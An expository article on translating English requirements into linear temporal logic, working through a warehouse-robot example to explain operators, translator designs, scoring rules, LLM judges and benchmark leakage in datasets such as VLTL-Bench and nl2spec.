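# Measuring how translators from natural language to temporal logic withstand paraphrase, distractors and adversarial text

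## From an English requirement to a temporal-logic formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. An engineer can use it to state that something never happens, that it eventually happens, or that one condition holds until another becomes true. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and it has since spread to robot planning, driving rules and aerospace. Requirements usually start out as English sentences, so somebody has to turn them into formulas. A translator is a program that does this automatically. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often report accuracy above 90%. Far fewer people have checked whether the same translators still get the formula right after someone rewords the sentence, adds irrelevant text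 or deliberately tampers with it.

People often make mistakes when they write LTL by hand, which is one reason to want a translator. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students in a university logic course, and researchers who already knew some LTL, to write formulas for short English sentences. The students got 47% of them wrong and the researchers 28%. The study grew out of a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing LTL, and neither he nor most of the audience noticed.

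### Traces and operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which in standard LTL is an infinite sequence of states, one per time step. In each state, every atomic proposition (a basic statement such as "the alarm is on") is either true or false, so a list of the true ones describes the state completely. The table defines the five temporal operators. In it, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and the right-hand column gives the condition for each formula to hold at state i.

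| Formula | Read as | Holds at state i when |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at i and at every later state |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at i or at some later state |
| X φ | next φ | φ holds at state i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some state k ≥ i, and φ holds at every state from i up to but not including k |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds at i and forever after |

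The temporal operators combine with the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and they nest to any depth. X and U would be enough, because F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at state 0.

Now take an instruction to a warehouse robot: "Whenever the alarm sounds, stay out of the loading bay until a supervisor gives the all-clear." Let *alarm* mean that the alarm is sounding, *bay* that the robot is in the loading bay, and *clear* that a supervisor is giving the all-clear. The reference formula, meaning the one to treat as the correct translation, is

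G(alarm → (¬bay W clear))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The part in the inner brackets holds if the robot keeps out of the bay until the all-clear, or forever if no all-clear comes. The arrow makes this a requirement only when the alarm is sounding, and G applies the whole rule at every state. Here are two traces, with the true propositions listed under each state.

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 onward |
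|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | none | alarm | none | none | none |
| Trace B | bay | alarm | bay | clear | none |

In trace A the alarm sounds once, at state 1, no supervisor ever responds, and the robot never enters the bay. Only state 1 needs checking, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. From state 1 on the robot stays out forever, which is the second way to satisfy W, so trace A satisfies the formula. In trace B the robot is in the bay at state 0, which is allowed because no alarm has sounded yet. It is out at state 1 but back in at state 2, one state before the all-clear, so trace B violates the formula.

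If U replaces W, trace A fails as well, because U requires the all-clear to arrive eventually. English doesn't mark this difference. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses U to formalize a sentence much like the loading-bay one, in which a robot at street 5 must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. U is a sensible choice there, since the robot can drive to house 4 by itself and getting there is plausibly part of the job, whereas the warehouse robot can't make a supervisor give the all-clear. People also confuse the two operators. When Greenman and colleagues had students translate formulas into English, half of one year's class and nine of eleven students the next year read U as W.

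The reference formula also assumes a meaning of "sounds" that not everyone may share. If the alarm is still ringing in the state after the all-clear, the duty starts over and the robot needs a second all-clear. Someone who takes "sounds" to mean only the moment the alarm goes off would write a different formula, and such disagreements make translators harder to score.

Two variants of LTL are common in work on translators. One uses the same symbols over finite traces, which suits robots whose missions end. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, give a formula that means "every other step" on infinite traces but that no finite trace can satisfy. The other variant is signal temporal logic (STL), which Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, describe as a language for real-valued signals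 with time bounds on the operators, so that F[0,10] means "at some point in the next ten time steps". A translator into STL has to get numbers, units and thresholds right as well as the logical structure. *ReasonSTL* (2026) contrasts this with the purely symbolic propositions of most LTL work.

### Lifting, translation and grounding

English and colleagues complain that researchers call several different tasks "translation", and they separate these tasks. Many systems do only some of them, or do them all in a single step, but the loading-bay sentence is easier to follow through them one at a time.

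Lifting replaces the concrete phrases with placeholders. The sentence becomes "Whenever prop_1, stay out of prop_2 until prop_3", and a dictionary records that prop_1 stands for "the alarm sounds", prop_2 for "the loading bay" and prop_3 for "a supervisor gives the all-clear". A hospital or chip-factory requirement with the same logical structure would produce the same lifted sentence, so a model trained on lifted sentences doesn't need to learn the vocabulary of each domain.

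The main difficulty is deciding where a phrase begins. "Stay out of" contains a negation, and a lifter might well replace all of "stay out of the loading bay" with prop_2. The next stage then receives "Whenever prop_1, prop_2 until prop_3" and writes a formula with no ¬ in it. If the system later links prop_2 to its condition for being in the loading bay, the formula requires the robot to remain in the bay after every alarm. English and colleagues included an "avoid" action in one of their test scenarios to provoke this sort of confusion, since "avoid" can name an action or mean "always not". *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) identifies another hazard. A language model doing the lifting may alter the sentence to make it sound more natural, so the paper instead uses a model that only labels the existing words.

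Translation in the narrow sense turns the lifted sentence into a lifted formula, here G(prop_1 → (¬prop_2 W prop_3)). If the translator drops the outer G, the result, prop_1 → (¬prop_2 W prop_3), is still valid LTL and looks plausible, but it applies only at state 0. Trace B, where the robot drives back into the bay during an alert, now passes because the alarm was silent at the start. This is a weakening error, meaning that the wrong formula permits everything the correct one permits and more. A missing "always" was also the most common mistake among the people Greenman and colleagues tested, and each of their English-to-LTL questions drew at least one answer with it.

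Grounding links each proposition to a named condition in the actual system. Schön and colleagues express the link as a labeling function, which maps each physical state of the system to the set of propositions that hold in it and so turns a run of the robot into a trace. A requirement's wording can differ greatly from the condition's name. In the warehouse data of English and colleagues, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" must become *deliver(bench, loading_dock)*. In the loading-bay example, the warehouse software might have one condition called *supervisor_clear* and another called *bay_clear*, which is true when no pallets are blocking the bay. If a translator picks *bay_clear*, the logic is right, but the robot goes back in as soon as the pallets are gone, without waiting for the supervisor. When English and colleagues tested the stages separately, grounding was the weakest,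 though the models they used for it (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini) are old.

### Kinds of translator

The oldest approach still in use matches the sentence to a fixed catalogue of patterns. *NL2LTL*, a Python package that Fuggitti and Chakraborti demonstrated in 2023, uses the DECLARE templates from business process management. A language-understanding engine picks out the template and the activities that fill it, and the package returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a confidence score and a gloss in plain English. In their own sample output for the request "Send me a Slack after receiving a Gmail", the top candidate has a confidence of 0.9999997, but it requires every Slack message to be followed directly by a Gmail, which appears to have the order backwards. A catalogue-based translator also can't produce the intended formula if no combination of its patterns expresses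 it.

Fine-tuned sequence models learn the mapping from examples. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) trained Google's T5, a fairly small language model, on about 28,000 pairs of lifted sentences and lifted formulas (in STL, which covers LTL when time is discrete). For roughly half of the pairs, a program generated random formulas, GPT-3 described them in English, and human annotators corrected the descriptions. To translate a full sentence, NL2TL uses GPT-3 to replace the propositions with placeholders, translates the lifted sentence with T5, and then puts the propositions back.

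The third approach prompts a large general-purpose language model, with no further training. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a short explanation of the operators and two worked examples, then asks for the formula and sub-translations, which pair fragments of the sentence with fragments of the formula. The user can edit any fragment and run the model again. In one case, the tool, running on OpenAI's Codex, translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a & b), which requires both to hold at all times. The same error in the loading-bay formula would require the alarm to ring forever. Changing the fragment for "b holds as well" to "-> b" corrected Codex's translation.

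Newer designs vary these ideas. Saha and colleagues collect formulas from several language models, compute the traces on which the candidates disagree, and use judgments about those traces to refine the formulas. Schön and colleagues replace text generation with a small classifier that builds the formula from the top down, choosing one symbol for each open slot. The classifier takes five rounds to build their parking-lot formula, which has the same shape as the loading-bay one. Every formula built this way is well-formed, but it can still be the wrong one.

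### What happens to the formula afterwards

Four kinds of tool commonly use the resulting formula. A model checker checks whether every possible run of a system model satisfies it. A controller synthesis tool computes a controller that makes every run satisfy the formula. A planner searches for a course of action that satisfies it; in Fuggitti and Chakraborti's application, software compiles the LTL patterns into the planner's input language so that the plans must obey them. A runtime monitor checks the system against the formula during operation.

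The monitor is the easiest to follow step by step. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a technique called progression, in which the monitor looks at the current state and rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must still satisfy. With the loading-bay formula, as long as the alarm is silent, the rewriting gives back the same formula. When the alarm sounds with the robot outside and no all-clear yet, it gives

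(¬bay W clear) ∧ G(alarm → (¬bay W clear))

so there is now a live duty next to the standing rule. An all-clear removes the live duty. If the robot enters the bay first, the formula reduces to "false" and the monitor reports a violation.

Without the outer G, the formula reduces to "true" at state 0, where the alarm is silent, and the monitor has nothing left to check. A model checker would pass a robot that drives into the bay during every alarm, provided its model starts with the alarm off, and a synthesis tool could build that robot and supply a proof of correctness. These tools would all be working correctly, because the formula is the only statement of the requirement they receive. If it is wrong, they will, in Greenman and colleagues' words, "blindly apply this property". Fushimi and colleagues make the same point about planners, whose behavior can satisfy the formula and still not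 be what the user wanted.

Some translation errors are noticed because they make synthesis fail. If a translator writes U where the loading-bay formula has W, a synthesis tool that has no control over the supervisor will find no controller that guarantees the formula, and somebody will investigate. An error that weakens the formula gives the tools less to enforce, so it tends to go unnoticed. To catch it, a person has to compare the formula with the sentence, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that this is hard without training in formal methods, which most users of a translator lack. Explanations in English help to some extent. Even readers who don't know LTL can see from the gloss under the Slack and Gmail formula that the order is wrong.

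## When a translation counts as correct

A robustness test compares a translator's scores on original and altered text, so it needs a rule for scoring each formula. The choice of rule alone can change a translator's score by more than 20 percentage points.

### Strings, logic and traces

The cheapest rule is exact string match, which compares the text of the output with the text of the reference formula, usually after tidying up spaces and operator symbols. It rejects many formulas that are right. Another way to write the loading-bay requirement is

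¬F(alarm ∧ ¬(¬bay W clear))

or "it never happens that the alarm sounds and the robot then breaks the rule". This permits exactly the same traces as the reference, but a string comparison marks it wrong. Partial credit for similar text doesn't help much, since swapping W for U changes one character and also changes the meaning. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FVEval*, tested this on hardware assertions, which are temporal-logic statements about a chip design. On 79 assertions written by engineers, they found almost no correlation (below 0.1) between formal correctness and BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest BLEU score of the eight models and got 20% of the assertions right. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on BLEU and got 46% right.

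Logical equivalence ignores how a formula looks and asks whether it is true of the same traces as the reference. For an output φ and a reference ψ, that takes two checks:

- φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, so no trace satisfies the output and violates the reference.
- ψ ∧ ¬φ is unsatisfiable, so no trace satisfies the reference and violates the output.

Spot, a widely used software library, checks whether two formulas are equivalent by turning them into automata and looking for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) defines its success rate as the share of test sentences whose formula is equivalent to the reference. The checker has to use the same kind of trace as the reference, finite or infinite, because two formulas can be equivalent over one kind and not over the other. The output must also use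 the same proposition names as the reference, so a formula with *alert* in place of *alarm* fails even if its logic is correct.

A third rule is to check whether the output gives the right verdict on each of a set of sample traces. English and colleagues score grounded translations this way, using traces that satisfy the requirement and traces that violate it. The method needs no reference formula, and someone who can't read LTL can still label a trace. But the result depends heavily on which traces are in the sample, as with the earlier formula that lost its G, alarm → (¬bay W clear).

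| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 onward | Reference | Without G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace C | alarm | bay | none | none | violated | violated |
| Trace D | none | alarm | bay | none | violated | satisfied |

In trace C, the alarm sounds at state 0 and the robot drives into the bay at the next state, and both formulas give the right verdict. In trace D, the same events happen one step later. The wrong formula tests for an alarm only at state 0, so it accepts the trace. This translation would get a perfect score on a test set in which every alarm sounded at state 0.

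Adding more traces that satisfy the reference wouldn't fix that. Any trace that satisfies the rule at every state also satisfies it at state 0, so only traces that violate the reference can reveal the missing G. In the extreme case, if a test used only satisfying traces, the formula "true", which permits every trace, would get a perfect score.

### Errors that permit too much or too little

The missing G is a weakening error. In a strengthening error, the wrong formula permits only some of the traces that the correct one permits. Some formulas have both errors, so they permit some traces they should exclude and exclude some they should permit. The two equivalence checks already show which kind of error occurred, since each failed check comes with a trace on which the formulas disagree.

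| Output | Permits a trace that the reference forbids | Forbids a trace that the reference permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬F(alarm ∧ ¬(¬bay W clear)) | no | no | equivalent |
| alarm → (¬bay W clear) | yes: trace D | no | weakening |
| G(alarm → (¬bay U clear)) | no | yes: trace A, where no all-clear comes | strengthening |
| alarm → (¬bay U clear) | yes: trace D | yes: alarm at state 0, no all-clear, robot always outside | both |

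An ordinary accuracy score gives zero to each of the last three rows. Two translators can therefore both score 90% even if one makes only strengthening errors, which tend to show up in use, and the other makes only weakening errors, which tend not to.

Whether weakening is the worse error, though, depends on what the formula is for, as *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) points out in work on first-order logic and cloud security rules. An enforced formula must not permit anything the requirement forbids, while a formula used as an assumption must not claim more than the requirement guarantees. For example, another team might schedule forklifts in the warehouse and take the robot's rule as given. If their copy has U instead of W, they will assume that an all-clear always comes, and their proof may depend on it. A majority vote among candidate formulas offers limited protection,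 since it picked a formula that was unsafe for its role in 25% of the 20 cases that experts adjudicated.

Besides exact equivalence, Kang and colleagues report "partial" equivalence, which counts an assertion if it implies the reference or the reference implies it. GPT-4o's score rises from 45.6% to 58.2% under this looser rule. They argue, sometimes fairly, that engineers' descriptions are often loose enough to make such answers reasonable. But the rule treats assertions that are too weak the same as those that are too strong. It even accepts a formula that requires nothing, because every reference implies "true".

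This problem appears in two of their worked examples. In the first, the English asks that data pushed into a queue eventually comes out. GPT-4o's assertion uses a weak form of waiting with no deadline, which no run can violate in SystemVerilog because the data could always come out later. It still got partial credit. In the second, the reference allows at most one of three signals to be on, while GPT-4o's version is weaker and only forbids all three being on at once, so it permits any two. The annotation beside the example reverses the direction of the implication, which is an easy mistake when the score doesn't depend on it.

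A graded measure of distance between formulas has a similar problem. *ACoRe* (2023), a tool for resolving conflicts between requirements, estimates how similar two formulas are by approximately counting the traces that satisfy them, up to a set length. Exact counting takes a lot of computation, and *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) cites an algorithm for it whose complexity is double-exponential in the size of the formula. A metric is also symmetric by definition, so it can show how far apart two formulas are but not which one permits more. Reporting weakenings and strengthenings separately is simpler and more useful, and it needs no extra computation once the two equivalence checks have run.

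### A language model as judge

Mismatched proposition names are one of the main reasons to score translations with a language model. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, study translation into ATL and ATL\*, logics that also express what a group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. Their translators make up their own proposition names, so an equivalence checker would reject *patient_discharged* where the reference has *discharged*. The researchers therefore check for an exact match and pass everything else to a judge, a language model that is given the sentence, the reference and the output and answers yes or no with a reason. They ran six judges on the same prompt.

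Under the prompt, the judges must accept extra brackets, reordered operands of "and" and "or", and new names that are clear aliases of something in the sentence. They must reject any change of temporal operator, scope, polarity or group of agents. They must also reject rewrites that are logically equivalent, such as ¬p ∨ q for p → q, or true U p for F p. An equivalence checker accepts these rewrites but rejects new names, so the two kinds of score are hard to compare even when both are called semantic accuracy.

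GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% without examples in its prompt, and exact matches contributed only 21.3 of those points. Aruta and colleagues conclude that exact match badly understates translation quality. That seems right, but under these rules the gap comes mostly from differences in names and formatting.

To check the judges, two experts labeled 599 outputs, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed. The table shows how often each judge matched the experts' label on the 598 outputs where the experts reached agreement. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

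| Judge | Agreement with experts | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 was the best translator in the study but one of the worst judges. With a few examples in its prompt, it scored 85.6% as a translator when Llama-3.3-70B judged its outputs and 63.4% when it judged them itself. Most of the disagreement was about renaming. Llama accepted 1,167 outputs that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both rejected. Experts had labeled 186 such cases and agreed with Llama in 160 of them.

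Aruta and colleagues summarize this as an inverse relationship between judge reliability and translator strength. I put less weight on that than on the size of the effect, because they used only six judges and one prompt, and most of the dispute was over what counts as a clear alias. Defining that more clearly in the prompt might change the ranking.

The experts could be wrong too. One sentence in the audit requires, among other things, that a request stay pending until someone supplies a missing detail. A fine-tuned Qwen-Coder-7B translated it with the two sides of every U swapped. Since φ U ψ is true at once if ψ already holds, the swapped version is true whenever the request is pending at that moment, even if it doesn't stay pending. By the definition of U, all six judges were right to reject the output. The experts disagreed at first, then talked it over and accepted it.

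*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) reports more favorable results for judges, in translation into the proof language Lean. An expert reviewed 138 translations that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had both accepted, and agreed that 135 were faithful. The sample contained no rejected translations, so it can't show how often the judges reject good ones, which was GPT-5.2's main fault in the ATL study. A very strict judge would reject many good translations and still be right about nearly all the ones it accepted.

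Strict name matching is a particular problem for robustness tests. If a paraphrase changes "the alarm sounds" to "the siren goes off", a translator that makes up its own names may well switch from *alarm* to *siren_on*. A judge that rejects the new name will record a loss of accuracy even though the logic hasn't changed.

### Sentences with more than one fair reading

All of these rules depend on the reference being the only right answer, but many sentences with "until" can fairly be read as either U or W. Conditionals are even more ambiguous. According to *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), "if A, then B" has two logical readings, depending on whether B may also happen without A, and three temporal readings, in which B happens at the same time as A, immediately afterwards or at some later point. Together, these give six combinations.

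Human test-takers also give answers that fit a reasonable but unintended reading, and Greenman and colleagues labeled these separately. For example, they expected F(Blue) for "Blue will turn on", but some students wrote a formula that also requires the blue light to be off at the start. They gave this label to 18 of 285 answers from one year's students and, after rewording some questions, to one of 58 answers from a different, more experienced group.

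Strict scoring accepts one designated reading of each sentence. Lenient scoring accepts any reading on a list of plausible ones. Fushimi and colleagues' work on signal temporal logic shows what such a list looks like. Their main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", where the last phrase can apply to the whole task or only to the trip to C:

- whole task: F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10]¬A
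- trip to C only: F[0,10]B ∨ (F[0,10]C ∧ G[0,10]¬A)

The second formula is weaker because it lets the robot drive through A on its way to B. Their parser ranks it first, with a probability of 0.68. A translator that returned only this formula would be correct under lenient scoring, but under strict scoring it would make a weakening error if the dataset's author intended the whole task.

Fushimi and colleagues listed two to five readings for each of five ambiguous sentences and asked ChatGPT to produce them. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a listed reading. For a sentence about reaching B and then C while avoiding A, neither of its two formulas matched, mostly because it started the avoidance period at the wrong moment. Accepting any listed reading therefore still catches real errors, at least when the list comes from an analysis of the sentence. If someone writes the list after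 seeing the outputs, it is much easier to find a reason to accept each one.

Aruta and colleagues use a third, stricter rule for ambiguous sentences like "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". This could mean that each rover can do so alone or only as part of a team, and the translator must return both formulas. GPT-5.4, with examples in its prompt, did so for 68% of 31 such sentences, compared with 88% on sentences with a single reading. An output with one good formula out of two could therefore pass under one of the three rules, fail under another, and pass or fail by chance under the remaining one.

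Lenient scoring misses some inconsistencies in a robustness test. A translator that uses W for one wording of the loading-bay rule and U for another gets full marks both times, though the two formulas would lead to different systems. Strict scoring detects the change but may penalize the translator for choosing a reading that the English allows. Publishing both scores shows how much of the result depends on ambiguity.

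It also helps to know exactly where the readings differ. Acar and Goldweber compute an "ambiguity residue", a formula that describes the cases the candidates leave undecided. For the loading-bay rule, with U and W as the two readings, the residue would contain the traces where the robot obeys the W version but some alarm never gets an all-clear. The question for whoever wrote the requirement is then what should happen if the supervisor never responds.

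### Checks that need no reference

Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference formula, so developers check the output in other ways. A parser can check whether it is well-formed. A tool like Spot can check whether it is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it, and whether it is non-trivial, meaning that at least one trace also violates it. An output that fails any of these checks is almost certainly wrong. Passing all three is much weaker evidence that it is right, since the loading-bay formula passes them even without its G.

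In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) use Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, to turn a requirement into a restricted form of English that a parser can convert to LTL. Spot then checks the formula, and a repair step tries to fix failures. They tested the translator on a tenth of a corpus of 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains. Of its outputs, 86.2% parsed and were satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference.

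Both percentages refer to all test sentences, and together they imply that about two thirds of the outputs that passed the checks were wrong. At most 27.8% of outputs can have both passed the checks and been correct, so at least 86.2 − 27.8 = 58.4% passed but were wrong, which is about 68% of those that passed. Quansah and Bonnah's separate breakdown of errors implies a slightly lower figure of 65%. Of the 72.2% of outputs that were wrong, 71.6% had passed the checks, which is 51.7% of all outputs.

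An output counts as "wrong" here if it isn't equivalent to the one reference in the corpus, so some of these outputs may be acceptable if the requirement has a second fair reading or the reference is mistaken. Still, when Quansah and Bonnah went through 100 of the errors that passed, they attributed 41% to the wrong logical scope, such as (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), and 28% to confusion between until, weak until and the related operator release. The general-purpose models they tested, all from 2024, did worse, partly because they often used proposition names that the input didn't define. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples, matched 15.4% of references.

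The checks were more useful in training. Quansah and Bonnah rewarded the model for outputs that parsed, passed the checks and needed no repair. The reward did not depend on the reference, so G p would have received the full reward for any requirement. Even so, the rate of equivalence with the reference was 27.8% with this training and 18.2% without it.

Some checks go further and compare the output with a trusted reference. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) tests whether every trace that the output permits also satisfies a set of known safety constraints, and uses any counterexample to correct the formula. This can catch errors that make the formula too weak, but only for rules that someone has already formalized. It would also accept a formula that never lets a robot move.

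Hardware engineers can also check whether an assertion holds for an existing design. Kang and colleagues count this as success in a task where models propose assertions for a circuit. One of GPT-4o's successful assertions states only that a certain state leads to one of three others, without specifying which inputs lead to which state. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that weak or vacuous assertions can be provable, and considers mutation testing stronger evidence. In mutation testing, engineers plant bugs in the design and check whether the assertion catches them. This exposes an overly weak assertion only if the planted bugs include some that it misses.

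## What accuracy on clean datasets measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test sentences that a translator gets right. It depends on the sentences as well as the translator, and their effect can be very large. For example, one fine-tuned version of T5, the small language model behind NL2TL, scored 100% in tests by English and colleagues. Another scored 22.3% when Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026), in *VERIFY*, tested it on a new corpus. A third scored 5.5% on 36 sentences that Cosler and colleagues collected from experts for nl2spec. The three had different training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the range is wide enough that readers need to know where the test sentences came from to interpret a score.

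### Where the sentences come from

The easiest way to build a test set is to fill templates. Someone writes a lifted sentence and its formula once, and a program replaces the placeholders with phrases from a word list. This yields thousands of sentences, each with a reference formula as correct as the template's. The sentences are often stilted, though. One in VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, begins "Take a photo of the motorcycle on northeast 10th avenue must keep holding".

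Commands written by crowd workers or paid annotators sound more natural but contain mistakes. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (Pan, Chou and Berenson, 2023) uses a dataset in which one person wrote "push the chair back into the purple room" for a task whose formula has the blue room, so a translator that follows the sentence is marked wrong.

A language model can also write the sentences, either from formulas or by paraphrasing existing text. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3 produce ten rewordings of each training sentence, and at least one rewording changed the meaning. The original instruction was for the robot to go to the blue or red room and finally to the yellow one. In GPT-3's version, anyone heading for the yellow room only has to pass through the blue or red room on the way, so a robot that never moves would satisfy this version but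 not the original.

Finally, some researchers collect requirements from textbooks and papers, or ask experts to write new ones. These sets rarely have more than a few hundred items. Many are public, so a language model may have seen the answers in training.

### Why a random split leaks templates

Developers usually divide a dataset at random, train on most of it and test on the rest. If the sentences were generated from templates, nearly every template appears in both parts. The test then measures only whether the translator can handle new nouns and verbs in sentence structures it saw in training.

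Human-written datasets have a similar problem when many commands share a formula. The drone dataset that Pan and colleagues used has 6,185 commands but only 343 formulas, an average of 18 commands per formula, and those formulas have only five different structures. If a random fifth of the data is used for testing and includes one command from a formula with 18, the chance that it also includes the other 17, leaving none for training, is about (1/5)^17, or less than one in 700 billion. Formulas with fewer commands are more likely to be missing from training, but they still have one of the same five structures. In another of the study's datasets, about a robot picking up and moving objects, all the formulas have the same structure.

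The remedy is to put all sentences from one template, or all formulas with one structure, on the same side of the split. A dataset whose formulas all have the same structure can't be split by structure, so it can only test vocabulary and phrasing.

### VLTL-Bench

English and colleagues took the 36 expert sentences from nl2spec, wrote seven more, and turned all 43 into templates. For each item, a program picks a template at random, fills it with actions and objects from one of three scenarios, and builds one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. GPT-4o then removes sentences it classifies as nonsensical or incorrect. In the warehouse scenario, a robot can search for, pick up and deliver 80 kinds of object. In the search-and-rescue scenario, a robot delivers aid and avoids threats. The third scenario involves controlling traffic lights and recording street events. Each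 scenario has roughly 7,300 to 7,500 sentences, or about 170 per template.

The benchmark scores each stage separately. The table gives the best result for each stage, with the model that produced it.

| Stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting: overlap with the correct phrases | 94.4% (GPT-4.1-mini) | 96.6% (GPT-4.1-mini) | 93.1% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| Translating correctly lifted sentences | 100% (T5-base) | 100% (T5-base) | 100% (T5-base) |
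| Grounding: single propositions | 82.3% (GPT-4o-mini) | 69.5% (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 34.4% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| Grounding: every proposition in the sentence | 68.6% (GPT-4o-mini) | 51.4% (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 13.0% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| End to end, with NL2TL as the translator | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The perfect scores in the second row are less impressive than they look, because lifting removes the vocabulary, which is nearly the only difference among the 170 sentences built from the same template. That leaves about 43 different test items. English and colleagues describe no step that keeps any of them out of the training data, so T5 could get 100% by memorizing 43 pairs. The same method scored between 94.9% and 99.9% on four older datasets, and two of the 99.9% scores came from datasets with only 37 distinct formulas each.

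Familiar templates also reveal conventions that the English leaves open. One of the nl2spec sentences starts "If b holds then, in the next step, c holds until a holds", and its formula has no outer G. A VLTL-Bench template that starts "If prop_1 holds and prop_2 holds next" does have one. Neither sentence starts with "always" or "whenever". Training on both templates shows a translator which one needs the G, which it would otherwise have to guess.

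A translator can also score high without memorization. Using GPT-4.1-mini, with no training on the templates, nl2spec translated 88.4% to 91.6% of the lifted sentences correctly. The program picks templates with equal probability, so each accounts for about 2.3% of the score, and a translator that failed on four or five of them would score in that range. The nl2spec sentences had been public for two years by then, so GPT-4.1-mini may have seen some of them, but most may just be easy for a 2025 model.

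The large loss between the second row and the last came mainly from grounding. English and colleagues used three small GPT models for this step, with two kinds of prompt. One contained nine worked examples from all three scenarios, and the other contained three examples from the relevant scenario and its configuration file. The warehouse file, as printed, lists the robot's actions and shows that items and locations have names, but it doesn't include those names. A model then has to guess that "long chair" refers to the item named *bench*. Stronger models would probably guess better, but a list of the valid names might help more.

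In the warehouse column, the best grounding method got every proposition right in only 13.0% of sentences, yet 46.2% of the final formulas counted as correct. This is probably because the end-to-end test used traces. Eight of the nine end-to-end scores in the study are identical to the share of formulas that gave the right verdict on both sample traces, and a wrongly grounded formula can easily give the right verdict on both. For example, a requirement might say that the robot must always be delivering a bench, idling or searching for a wine glass, and the translator might write *cup* for *wine_glass*. If the robot idles throughout the good trace and does none of these things in the bad one, the wrong formula passes. The trace test also started from correctly lifted sentences, so the end-to-end scores may leave out lifting errors. They are best read as upper limits on how often the whole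 formula was right.

In December 2025, English and colleagues released a revised version whose abstract mentions four state spaces instead of three. The new abstract also drops the statement that existing systems lift and translate reliably but struggle with grounding. The scores above come from the earlier version.

### The nl2spec hard set

The 36 sentences behind most of those templates were originally a test set. Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences they thought would challenge a neural translator. Each entry had to be a single sentence with at most five propositions, named *a* to *e*, so a translator has almost no lifting or grounding to do. The experts worked in a shared document to avoid duplicates. Scoring is strict and uses the expert's own reading as the reference.

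Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, later ran their own tool on the set and listed the earlier scores next to their results.

| System | Model | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NL2LTL | Rasa | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned T5 | T5-base | 5.5% |
| nl2spec | Bloom-176B | 13.8% |
| nl2spec | GPT-3.5 | 33.3% |
| nl2spec | Codex | 44.4% |
| nl2spec, with four of the test items in the prompt | Codex | 58.3% |
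| nl2spec, with corrections by a user | Codex | 86.1% |
| LTLGuard, without overlapping examples | Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0% |
| LTLGuard, with overlapping examples | Qwen2.5-14B | 75.0% |

The T5 in this table got two sentences right, while the T5 that English and colleagues trained, which is the same size, got everything right on sentences built largely from the same 36. Training on the templates probably explains much of the difference. But other researchers had trained the weaker T5 on different, more structured text, so the test sentences may have been unfamiliar to it in several ways. A controlled test would train one model twice, with and without the test templates, and keep everything else the same.

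Test sentences can also appear in the prompt. Cosler and colleagues drew four examples at random from the 36 test sentences, added them to Codex's prompt and left them in the test. The number of correct translations rose from 16 to 21, which they call a slight improvement. Codex had previously failed on three of the four, so if it got all four right with the answers in its prompt, three of the five extra successes came from copying. The score on the other 32 sentences would then have risen from 15 to 17, or from 47% to 53%.

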